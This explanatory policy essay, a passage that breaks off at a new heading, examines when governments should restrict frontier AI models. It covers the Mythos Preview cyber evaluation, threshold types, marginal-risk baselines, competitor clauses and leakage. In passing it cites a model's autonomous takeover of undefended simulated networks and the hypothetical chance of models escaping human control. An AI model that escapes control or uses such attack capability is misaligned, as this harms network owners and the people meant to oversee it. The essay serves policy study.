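# When governments should act on dangerous-capability evaluations of AI: thresholds where marginal risk outweighs marginal benefit

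## What does it mean for a government to act on a dangerous-capability evaluation?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause serious harm. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports one such test, which the British government ran on a model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. The model could find and exploit software flaws. It solved 73 percent of the expert-level exercises and took over an entire simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. Hindustan Times' *White House Opposes Anthropic’s Plan to Expand Access to Mythos Model* reports that by the end of the month, officials in Washington had told Anthropic that they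 opposed giving roughly 70 more organisations access to the model.

*White House opposes Anthropic plan to expand Mythos AI technology access* (Lowenkron and Anderson, 2026) reports that an administration official confirmed the objection. Officials cited security, and some also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without hampering the government's own use of the model. A test score does not settle whether to expand access in a case like this, because neither reason is a level on a test.

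An intervention threshold, or trigger point, is the point at which a government acts on a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, proposed one possible threshold in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Under its proposal, the government would consider stepping in once a model's marginal risks substantially outweigh its marginal benefit. Marginal risk is the expected harm with the model minus the expected harm in a baseline situation used for comparison. Marginal benefit is the expected good with the model minus the expected good in that baseline.

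### From a test result to a decision

Several steps lie between an evaluation score and government action. The evaluation measures only capability, meaning what the model did on a particular task under particular conditions. Mythos Preview was tested on capture-the-flag contests, in which the player breaks into a system to retrieve a hidden token, and on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network.

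A threat scenario comes next. It describes who would misuse the capability and how. A criminal gang might use the model to lock up a hospital's records. An intelligence service might use it to speed up work its own staff can already do, and the same score matters less in that case because the model adds less. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the term "risk model" for a map of such pathways from capability to harm.

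Analysts use the scenarios to estimate risk, which combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The estimate depends on how many people want to do the harm, how capable they are, whether they can get the model, and how well their targets defend themselves, none of which is measured by testing the model. The simulated networks in the British test had no active defenders or security monitoring, as The Decoder noted, so the 3 in 10 success rate does not give the chance of taking over a real network such as a bank's. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reports sceptics' observation that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performs about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet its launch led to no catastrophe. This is a fair warning against inferring risk directly from benchmark scores, but it is weak evidence that the risk was low, because no disaster soon after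 launch is the most likely outcome even for a model that raises the yearly chance of one by several percentage points.

Officials then compare the risk estimate with a threshold and, if the estimate is higher, choose an action. In practice people often skip the estimate. Koessler and colleagues found in 2024 that developers setting limits for their own models mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely that harm was, which can make the limits too strict. A proper estimate also needs knowledge from both developers, who know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence on attackers and on weak points in society's defences.

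### Compute, capability and risk thresholds

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The EU AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary arithmetic steps) as posing systemic risk, and their providers must then evaluate the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Regulators can measure computation easily and forecast it early in development, but it is a poor measure of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, explains that better algorithms can yield high-risk systems with less computation than people once thought necessary, so a compute threshold may miss small dangerous models and overwhelm evaluators with large harmless ones. NTIA gave an example of this problem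 with a related measure, the number of parameters in a model. Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters beat Llama 2 with 70 billion on a number of benchmarks, yet only the older, weaker model was big enough to meet the US government's definition of a dual-use foundation model. Koessler and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum both want computation to serve only as a first filter.

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which a rule requires extra safeguards or restrictions. The Frontier Model Forum's example is a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising highly lethal and transmissible pathogens. Evaluators can test for that ability far more reliably than anyone can estimate the probability of an epidemic, and the Forum reports that developers use capability thresholds more than any other kind. However, these thresholds account poorly for context. The same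 ability is more dangerous in a model that anyone can use than in one limited to fifty vetted users, and more dangerous before potential targets have patched their software.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the probability of harm of a given size. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, Koessler and colleagues sketch a limit under which the likelihood that cybercriminals use a system to cause X amount of damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Of these measures, only the risk threshold refers to harm directly, but it is also the hardest to estimate. Aviation regulators have data and a good understanding of how aircraft fail. Frontier models have little record of past incidents, so estimates rely more on modelling and expert judgement, which are least reliable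 for rare catastrophes.

A bill drafted by Anthropic shows how hard it is to specify the probability of harm. The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers* describes a power to block the release of a model that imminently risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI that has gone beyond human control. In that account, the bill gives figures for the severity of the harm but describes its likelihood only with the word "imminently".

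Developers have also tried outcome-based thresholds, which the Frontier Model Forum illustrates with Meta's February 2025 policy. Such a threshold starts from a list of intolerable outcomes and depends on whether a model could uniquely enable a scenario that leads to one of them. Because "uniquely" implies a comparison with the attacker's other tools, this approach is close to the idea of marginal risk.

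### Deriving a capability limit from a risk limit

Koessler and colleagues address the measurement problem by giving risk thresholds and capability thresholds different roles. In their diagram, a developer can use a risk threshold directly, by estimating each model's risk and comparing it with the limit, or indirectly, by using the limit to help set capability thresholds and then testing each model against those. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and decide mainly by the capability thresholds. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use broad safety goals to judge whether power plants need new general requirements.

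A calculation with invented numbers illustrates the indirect route. Suppose a government will tolerate an increase of 1 percentage point in the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack. Analysts expect 20 groups to make one serious attempt each per year with the model's help. The attempts succeed or fail independently, and none would succeed without the model. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^20, which stays within 0.01 only if *p* is at most about one in 2,000. The capability threshold is then the test performance that corresponds to that success rate against a real, defended target. If safeguards stop nine out of ten groups, two attempts remain, and the tolerable success rate rises to about one in 200.

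If the analysts miscounted and there are 200 groups, the tolerable rate drops to one in 20,000. A capability threshold therefore includes all the guesswork in the risk estimate behind it, even when it is treated as the "measurable" alternative. The advantage is that experts make the guess, and other experts can attack it, before there is a finished model with a launch date. Koessler and colleagues give this as a main argument for thresholds in general, because a company that looks at a risk estimate only after the model is finished has strong reasons to find it acceptable.

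They think risk thresholds should inform decisions but not determine them, at least until the estimates become more reliable. A developer might reasonably keep a capability threshold despite an unfavourable risk estimate because the capability has substantial benefits or the estimate looks unreliable. They also expect some gaming, since a hard limit gives people a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to split a scenario among several assessors, so that one estimates how much a model helps with the idea for a biological weapon, another how much it helps with acquiring the agent, and so on through to release.

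All this is advice to companies. Koessler and colleagues say less about governments. They argue that regulators should explore risk thresholds because regulators are the most legitimate actors to decide how much risk a society accepts. But while a company that crosses its own threshold can add safeguards and carry on, a government also needs to know what to do when the safeguards are not good enough or the company disagrees.

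### The possible actions

From the mildest to the strongest, a government can:

1. Ask for information. The developer hands over test results, security measures or incident records, and users notice nothing.
2. Require testing. Officials define which models must undergo evaluation before release, and by whom.
3. Require safeguards. The developer may release the model once it has added protections, for instance controls on fine-tuning (further training by a customer) with biological or chemical data.
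4. Stage access. Vetted users get the model first and the public later. The dispute of April 2026 was about the size of such a stage, and in late June the US government let some American companies have Mythos, as Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*, reported.
5. Delay release. Nobody outside the developer gets the model until a set date, or until the developer has met a condition.
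6. Withdraw the model. People who already use it lose it. Day (2026), in *White House Bars Foreign Nationals From Anthropic’s ‘Mythos’ AI*, described a case from mid-June, when a White House bar on foreign users ended with Anthropic saying that it would disable Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all customers.
7. Halt training. The developer stops before the finished model exists, so officials have to rely on tests of an unfinished version or on a forecast.

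Measures further down the list burden developers and users more, so they should require stronger evidence. NTIA argued that keeping a model or its weights from the public would substantially burden the open-model ecosystem and should require significant evidence of risk.

Governments have fewer options for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Users can remove the safeguards with a little further training, and no one can withdraw a file that thousands of people have copied. A government that wants to limit access therefore has to act before the model is released.

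Some of the best responses may target something other than the model. NTIA noted that risk reduction often works better further downstream. If a model helps people make a dangerous object, officials can restrict the materials. If it writes convincing phishing emails, better filters help. Owners of exposed systems can also make them harder to break into.

### The NTIA proposal of 2024

The idea of weighing marginal risk against marginal benefit entered US policy through the narrower question of how to handle powerful models with widely available weights. In an executive order of October 2023, President Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to study these models and recommend policy. NTIA, an agency within the Commerce Department, invited comments, received 332, and published its report in July 2024.

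NTIA recommended three steps. The government should first collect evidence through audits, research and a portfolio of risk cases, each with indicators, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses. It should then evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds. At this step, NTIA wanted officials to watch the "policymaking runway", the time between a leading closed model gaining a capability and an open-weight model matching it, because that is how long a government has to prepare. The last step was to act, which meant that the government should keep the ability to intervene and consider intervening once the thresholds are crossed "such that the marginal risks substantially outweigh the marginal benefit".

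Under that sentence, officials need only consider an intervention once the line is crossed. The risks must outweigh the benefits by a substantial margin, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy read the sentence as setting a "relatively high standard". Elsewhere in the report, the option to restrict depends on risks that "sufficiently" outweigh the benefits. NTIA quantified neither standard. Its "risk thresholds" are levels on indicators, such as the amount of training a person needs to build a weapon with a model's help. Koessler and colleagues instead use the term for limits on the probability of harm.

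NTIA added a worked example to illustrate the process, not to recommend thresholds. In the example, the risk is that a model helps a domestic attacker make a weapon. A grid lists options for each combination of the attacker's level of education and the difficulty of obtaining the materials. If a person with a specialised master's degree could make the weapon with materials from a specialty supplier that faces no legal restrictions, then under the grid the agency in charge should consider restricting either certain models or the materials. If the materials come only from heavily regulated sellers, the example includes no action when the attacker needs at least a master's degree, but the option is to restrict models when a hobbyist could make the weapon.

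An official who knew two facts could look up the answer in this grid. It is the only example in which the proposal is concrete enough to apply, but it leaves out benefits, which are half of the comparison. NTIA had written that benefit indicators should count where they matter.

In its fact sheet of 30 July 2024, NTIA (2024) advised the government to monitor the risks but not to restrict the weights of systems then available. This was mainly because there was too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. NTIA judged that no model of the day gave people more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It also argued that a ban would hamper the research needed to settle the matter, might drive investment and talent to more permissive countries, and would leave the risk in place if other countries kept publishing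 models. It conceded that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor or respond to many of these risks.

These reasons rest on the evidence available in mid-2024, and most of them may stop applying as the evidence changes. The British results for Mythos Preview are the kind of finding that NTIA wanted officials to look out for. NTIA also recognized that its approach might produce the evidence for a restriction too late for the restriction to work, because most research on capabilities uses models that developers have already released. Its solution was to test closed models as an early warning, which works only if the warning comes early enough for officials to act.

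American officials now make such decisions without a public rule. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) confirms that the United States still has no comprehensive federal law on AI. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that the administration has not published its framework for frontier models, so it is unclear even which models the framework covers. The 2024 formula, "marginal risk outweighs marginal benefit", is one possible way to fill this gap. For a government to be able to apply it as a rule, two officials with the same evidence would have to reach roughly the same answer, and a developer would have to be able to predict that answer before spending heavily on training.

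NTIA was writing about open weights, and by its definition a risk that closed models pose equally is not marginal. Mythos Preview is a closed model, so officials would have to choose something else to compare it with before they could apply the formula.

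## Marginal risk compared with what?

Marginal risk is the expected harm with a model minus the expected harm in the baseline, so it depends on which baseline officials choose. For any one kind of misuse, the expected harm in a year is roughly the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the damage from a success. A model can raise all three. For example, it can draw in people who would not otherwise have tried, which evaluators miss if they only test how well people perform. Marginal risk can also be negative, because defenders may use the model to find and repair weak points before attackers exploit them. Officials who count defensive use here should not count it again among the benefits.

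### One model, five baselines

In an invented example, criminals use a new model that finds and exploits software flaws to make 100 attempts a year on mid-sized companies. Five percent of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10 million, so the expected harm is $50 million a year. The marginal risk is the difference between that figure and the harm the criminals would have caused with whatever they would otherwise have used, so it depends on which alternative the model is compared with.

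| What the attackers have instead | Attempts that succeed | Expected harm per year | Marginal risk of the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI at all, only skill and reference books | 0.5% | $5 million | $45 million |
| Existing tools such as web search and standard hacking software | 1% | $10 million | $40 million |
| The developer's previous model | 3% | $30 million | $20 million |
| A competitor's closed model | 4% | $40 million | $10 million |
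| An open-weight model without its safeguards | 4.9% | $49 million | $1 million |

A government that tolerates $15 million of added harm would restrict this model under the first three baselines and approve it under the last two.

A comparison with a world without AI measures how much AI as a whole has changed the danger. For tests of misuse, existing tools are a natural baseline because an attacker has the internet anyway. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of language models that produce accurate information about pandemic-causing pathogens. This is less alarming than it sounds because the same information is on the public internet. But even this baseline is changing, since search engines now show AI-written answers above their results.

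The developer's previous model is the easiest baseline to test, because the developer has both versions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research nonprofit, cites the AI Security Institute's 2024 test of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an example. This comparison is useful only if the previous model was acceptable. Comparing with a competitor's model shows what happens if one developer holds back alone. Open-weight models are the baseline for the risk that would remain even if every company held back, because nobody can recall the copies.

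*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two types of baseline. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for instance by assuming only the technology of 2023, while a post-AI baseline includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Its review of company policies found that developers do not consistently specify which type they use. Two companies can therefore both report a low marginal risk but measure it against different baselines.

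In conventional risk management, people settle such questions before they look at results. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation usually first sets the scope, the context and the criteria for acceptable risk, then identifies and analyses the risks, and then reduces them until they are acceptable. The paper warns that emerging safety practices for frontier AI are often misaligned with such established frameworks. An official who follows the usual order would name the baseline before seeing the test scores, since one who picks it afterwards can reach almost any verdict in the table.

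When a government is deciding whether to restrict a model, the natural baseline is the world with the restriction in force. That world still contains any other models the government cannot or will not restrict, so the right baseline depends partly on which models the government can restrict.

### Six steps for assessing marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues wrote their framework for open-weight models, but most of it applies to any model. It has six steps:

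1. Name the threat. Analysts describe the misuse, who would carry it out, and with what resources. An individual hacker and a state agency use different methods, so they need separate analyses.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how much of this harm happens without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, both technical (spam filters) and legal (criminal penalties).
4. Gather evidence of what the model adds, given the existing risk and defences.
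5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition, including with the help of the same models.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

They then checked seven published studies of misuse against this list and found the analysis incomplete in six. They concluded that none of the six could show an increase in risk by itself, not that the six were wrong. This explains much of the dispute over open models. One side would describe a threat (step 1), the other would point to existing tools (step 2), and neither had measured how much risk the models added.

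They also worked through two cases and reached opposite results. For automated detection of software flaws, they judged the marginal risk of open models low. Attackers had long used fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs until it breaks, and free tools such as Metasploit. Defenders could use the same tools and had better access to their own systems than attackers did. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully automated the search for flaws with open models.

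They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. People had long used Photoshop to make such images, and a Telegram bot had produced over 100,000 sexualised images of women with earlier techniques. But users could fine-tune an open model to depict a specific person, and someone without skill could then make the images on a phone or laptop. A new tool can add considerable risk even when a substitute exists, if it is much cheaper or easier to use.

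The judgement on software flaws dates from February 2024 and assumes that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. The sixth step makes this assumption explicit, so readers can check it. In 2026, Mythos Preview showed skill in attacking undefended networks. That does not refute the assumption, but it is reason enough to repeat the analysis before applying the 2024 judgement to a newer model.

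Kapoor and colleagues list three limits of the framework. It provides no way to weigh marginal benefit against marginal risk, it covers only kinds of harm that people have already thought of, and it does not make companies and platforms coordinate. Because of the first limit, an official who completes all six steps has assessed only the risk side of the comparison that NTIA proposed.

### Why compare at all?

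Williams and colleagues note that a comparison can be meaningful even when nobody can estimate the absolute probability of a catastrophe. If volunteers with the model complete a task five times as often as volunteers without it, that result is informative whatever the chance of a real attack.

This problem also arises outside frontier AI. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) considers organisations that want to replace an existing process with an AI system. Often nobody knows how often the old process was right, because outcomes come late or never, checking is expensive, or records are incomplete. People simply came to regard it as safe. With a framework that compares the new system with the old one, organisations don't have to wait for verified answers that may never exist.

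Relative measures can rank models without any absolute probability, but a government weighing risk against benefit must also estimate how many people will try to cause harm and how much damage they would do. In the table above, the new model makes attempts five times as likely to succeed as existing tools do, whether criminals make 10 attempts a year or 1,000. The added harm is $4 million in the first case and $400 million in the second.

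### How small increments add up

Suppose a regulator approves any release that adds no more than 10 percent to the risk of the one before. If a developer makes ten releases, each exactly at the limit, the risk grows to 1.1^10, or about 2.6 times its starting level. A yearly chance of catastrophe that began at 1 in 1,000 would then be about 2.6 in 1,000, even though the regulator applied the rule correctly every time. At one release every two months, this would take less than two years.

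*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a developer can pass a stricter test by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. With twenty releases that each add 4.9 percent, for example, the risk also ends up about 2.6 times as high. The post adds that several developers contribute to the risk. If ten companies each add 1 percent in a month, the total grows by about 10 percent a month, or a factor of 3.3 over a year.

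The rule permits risk to grow by a factor of 2.6, but the actual increase may be smaller, because defenders may improve during the same two years and some releases may add no risk. The regulator could not learn the total increase from the approvals, since each one covers only the increase from the latest release. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines* draws the same conclusion about post-AI baselines in general, that each model can appear incrementally safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

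One remedy is to measure risk against a fixed reference date. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which concerns models with which a well-funded team could do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists. A footnote defines "otherwise" as having access only to the best AI models of 2023. Against a fixed baseline, the tenth release in the example shows an increase of 159 percent instead of 10.

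A baseline fixed at 2023 becomes harder to reproduce over time. To run a fair comparison in 2028, evaluators would need volunteers working with 2023 tools against 2023 defences, and most volunteers will by then be used to newer tools. A fixed baseline also doesn't measure the effect of restricting a particular model. Once an equivalent is freely available, a new model still looks dangerous compared with 2023, but keeping it from the public may prevent hardly any harm.

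Another remedy is a cumulative cap, such as a rule that total risk may not exceed twice its level on the reference date. In the example, the first seven releases pass, at 1.95 times the starting level, and the eighth fails, at 2.14. Applying the cap requires a reasonably good estimate of the total risk from all developers, whose risks overlap. This loses much of the appeal of relative measures and makes the cap close to an absolute limit on risk. A cap also favours developers who release early. The eighth model is refused even though it adds no larger a step than the others, and if the earlier models were open-weight, the government cannot withdraw them to make room under the cap.

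Risk accumulates because a relative rule permits an increase each time, so a relative rule that permits no increase avoids the problem. Williams and colleagues mention a principle of European transport regulation known by its French initials as GAMAB ("globally at least as good"), under which a new system must not be more dangerous than the existing state of the art. Risk can then only stay level or fall. This rule would be strict for frontier models, because a developer that adds a dangerous capability would have to add safeguards that fully offset it. The LessWrong post suggests a looser possibility, a limit on how fast risk may increase over time, though its author had not seen anyone propose one. A yearly limit would at least remove the reward for increasing risk in small steps.

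### Competitor clauses in company policies

Companies have already written the most permissive baselines into their own safety frameworks. Williams and colleagues found that thirteen organisations had published a framework by October 2025, and that at least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred explicitly or implicitly to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company with such a clause may lower its safeguards once a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones.

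The "Marginal risk" section of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which Williams and colleagues reproduce, allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer has released a system with high or critical capability and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are.

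Anthropic's clause has changed several times. In 2023 the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could loosen them if another developer was passing, or about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, credits that clause with being conditional and transparent, but observes that it relaxes commitments and does nothing to improve protection.

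In version 3.0, effective 24 February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around this issue. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic previously started from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors had not adopted similar ones. Now it starts from a lower level and will go higher if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. It kept its existing protections but dropped the implied promise to pause when it could not keep risk acceptable.

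Under the July 2026 version of its policy, if Anthropic finds that the risk from the whole industry is high and still justifies going ahead partly by pointing to other developers, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It must also publish how the comparison affected its decision, the benefits of continuing, and what it did to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must explicitly approve the risk report. Anthropic also commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its own contribution is small. None of the policy's capability thresholds covers cyberattacks, the subject of the British tests of Mythos Preview.

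Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while the rest continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful developer loses its ability to do safety research. It added in the policy that this situation had not yet arisen. Williams and Freund accept that the collective problem is real and prefer an open admission to a promise the company would not keep. They also point out that a firm that keeps a pause commitment alongside an escape clause has an incentive to argue that its marginal increase in risk is small even when it is not.

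Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can apply these clauses correctly. A company has to establish that the rival's model has passed the threshold, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that lowering its own would leave total risk about the same. Developers find even their own models hard to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had determined whether the model had passed the threshold that required them. A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and others cannot be seen in a model's behaviour.

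Even with perfect information, total misuse risk stays level only if attackers know that the rival's model is the weak one, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues call the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents work differently. Harm from bad medical advice, for example, grows with the number of people who receive it, so two chatbots that give such advice do more damage than one. And if each of two models has an independent 1 percent chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2 percent.

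They expect standards to erode either suddenly, when one company defects and the others follow to avoid a disadvantage, or gradually, as each makes a small, defensible reduction. They ask the reader to imagine an aircraft manufacturer or airline telling its regulator that it should be allowed weaker safety measures because a competitor has killed more passengers.

### "Others already offer this" as a defence

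A government will hear the same argument from developers. Anthropic argued in 2026 that other models showed the same flaws as its own. The argument has some merit for a company, which controls only its own models. But a government can act on several developers at once, so it could often change rivals' models too.

The difference can be very large. A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* supposed that each of three developers has an 80 percent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone and a 10 percent chance of making it safe, and that the first such AI decides the outcome. The chance of catastrophe is then 89.28 percent with three developers, 86.4 percent with two, and 72 percent with one. The third developer therefore adds less than 3 percentage points, and since the three are identical, each can truthfully claim to add only that much. These three additions sum to less than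 9 percentage points, although the total risk is 89 percent.

The probabilities are deliberately extreme, and the calculation treats the developers as independent. According to a footnote in the post, they use similar technology, so their failures would probably coincide, which makes each one's marginal contribution even smaller. If officials review the three companies one at a time, with the other two as the baseline, they can approve all of them and leave nearly the whole risk in place. The baseline for a joint review is a world with none of the three systems.

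This problem also arises in tort law. Williams and colleagues describe a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine owner can say that the worker would have developed the cancer without working at their mine. Courts in some jurisdictions still hold every owner liable.

So a government should use the defence to decide how wide a restriction has to be, and should not accept it merely because it is true. If the equivalent model belongs to a developer within the government's reach, officials can test both models and apply the same terms to both. This is also fairer, since restricting only one firm would send its customers to the rival without reducing the danger. If officials cannot test the rival's model in time, a short restriction on the first model is defensible while they do so, though they should expect some of the risk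 to move to the rival in the meantime.

Applying the same rule to every developer also gives each one a reason to be careful. Mengesha cites experiments modelled on climate policy, in which players must jointly pay to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the threshold's location or consequences are uncertain, contributions collapse, even among players who want to cooperate, because each expects the others to hold back. A company that is unsure whether its rivals will face the same rule has a similar reason to hold back on precautions.

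The defence deserves more weight when the government cannot restrict access to the substitute, for example because it is an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded or a foreign service that the government cannot block. Even then, the developer should have to show that the other model performs as well on the dangerous task, that its safeguards are no stronger, and that attackers know of it and can easily switch to it. A government can check these claims much better than a competitor can, because it can demand test results from every developer under its jurisdiction.

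Williams and colleagues read the code of practice under the EU AI Act as permitting comparison with open models for security risks, though it is less clear whether companies may use the comparison for safety risks. Distinguishing the two is sensible, because guarding a model's weights against thieves achieves little if equivalent weights are free to download, whereas safeguards on a popular chatbot still protect its users.

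### What a restriction buys when other models catch up

Leakage is the share of the averted risk that returns because another model supplies the same capability. It usually changes over time. A restriction may work well for some months, then poorly once someone publishes an open-weight model with the same capability.

Suppose that the restriction lasts *T* months, that the equivalent model appears after *L* months, and that from then on a share *s* of the risk returns. If the restricted model would have added the same amount of risk every month, the government averts

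*L* + (1 − *s*)(*T* − *L*)

months' worth of it. For a one-year restriction with *s* at 90 percent, a lag of three months averts 3.9 months' worth, a lag of six averts 6.6, and a lag of nine averts 9.3. Leakage over the whole year is about 68, 45 and 23 percent respectively. If an equivalent open-weight model is out already, *L* is zero and the restriction averts little more than one month's worth in twelve.

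The lag in this formula has to be measured on the dangerous task itself. An open-weight model can match a closed one on general benchmarks and remain behind on long cyberattacks, or the reverse, so a lag measured on cyber tasks should not be used as the lag for biological weapons. The lag starts when the closed model gains the capability. If it lasts six months and officials spend two of them deciding, the restriction is useful for only four. Policy can also change the lag. Withholding a model can slow imitators who would have trained their own systems on its answers, but it can also push investment towards countries that publish models freely, which was one of NTIA's concerns in 2024.

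The value of delaying a dangerous capability depends on how defenders use the time. If a model would add $10 million of expected harm a month, and an open-weight equivalent would cause the same harm from four months later, restricting the first model averts $40 million. If defenders use those four months to repair enough systems to halve the success rate of attacks, they also avert $5 million in each later month, or another $40 million over the remaining eight months of the year. Officials should credit the restriction only with repairs that defenders would otherwise have made later or not at all.

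For cyber risks, the obvious way to use the time is to give defenders the model first. Kapoor and colleagues report that language models had already extended the coverage of OSS-Fuzz, a popular tool for finding software flaws, and helped Google's VirusTotal service explain what malicious files do. With such help, software companies can repair their own code within weeks. A hospital that runs old equipment may need much longer to install the repairs, so four months protects some targets well and others hardly at all.

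Governments could use the time to tighten controls on biological materials, since Kapoor and colleagues caution that information might not be the main barrier to a biological attack. They see little prospect of stopping the spread of general models that can produce sexual imagery on a laptop, but they consider it feasible to act against models tailored for that purpose and against distribution of the images.

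Delay also gives institutions time to agree on who will do what. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies file plans in advance. Each plan would name the event that triggers it, the action to follow and the resources set aside. Without these plans in place before the restriction begins, defenders will spend part of a delay of a few months deciding who is responsible for repairs instead of making them.

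## What is the marginal benefit, and who loses it when access is restricted?

During the months of delay that a restriction gains, people who would have used the model for ordinary work go without it. Officials have to measure marginal benefit, the social benefit a model adds, against the same baseline they used for the risk. That baseline is the world with the restriction in force, where users still have the developer's older models, rivals' models and anything else the order doesn't cover.

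Kapoor and colleagues analyzed the benefits and risks of open models in separate steps, but defined only the risks relative to closed models or older technology. This difference matters only when someone subtracts the risks from the benefits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI as a whole brings a country $100 billion of benefit and $5 billion of expected harm a year, and that without the newest model it would bring $98 billion of benefit and $2 billion of expected harm.

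| Comparison | Added benefit | Added harm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All AI, against no AI | $100 billion | $5 billion | +$95 billion |
| Newest model, against older models | $2 billion | $3 billion | −$1 billion |
| Mixed: benefit of all AI, harm of the newest model | $100 billion | $3 billion | +$97 billion |

The first two rows are both correct, but only the second is relevant to whether to restrict the newest model. It shows that the country would be $1 billion better off without that model. An official who used the mixed row would approve almost any model. The opposite mixture, which blames the newest model for all $5 billion of harm, would make it look three times as bad as it is.

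Most published figures estimate the benefit of the whole technology, so using them to measure the loss from restricting one model overstates that loss. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025), for instance, projects that generative AI will raise GDP by 1.5 percent by 2035. A country that goes without one model for a month loses very little of that gain.

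### Social benefit and company revenue

A developer whose model is restricted will probably describe the damage in lost sales, which can overstate or understate what society loses. If customers switch to a rival's equally good model, the developer loses revenue but society loses almost nothing. People who used the model for free, however, lose a benefit that never showed up as revenue. Social benefit includes the developer's profit, what users gain beyond the price they pay, and effects on third parties, such as bank customers whose money is safer because someone used the model to repair the bank's software.

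In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimated how much users gain from AI. In March 2026 they asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in exchange for a sum drawn at random from seven amounts between $1 and $500. From the answers they calculated that the average user would want $124.50. For 115 million users, this comes to $172 billion a year, against worldwide consumer revenue of roughly $14 billion in 2025. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the total at $183 billion for July 2026, although the value per user had fallen slightly since March.

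The median user wanted only about $11 to give up access, but 12 percent refused even $500. The calculation caps valuations at $500, so this 12 percent accounts for about $60 of the $124.50 average. A government that restricts a model could therefore preserve much of its value by exempting a fairly small group of users, if it could identify them.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked hypothetical questions and left out profits and side effects such as faster science or lost expertise. The bigger problem for a decision about a single model is that they asked about losing every tool at once. People who used several tools did not value access significantly more than people who used one, which the researchers think may hint that the tools are close substitutes for the average user. If so, losing one chatbot while the others keep running would cost users far less than that chatbot's share of the $172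 billion.

### More code, but not much more software

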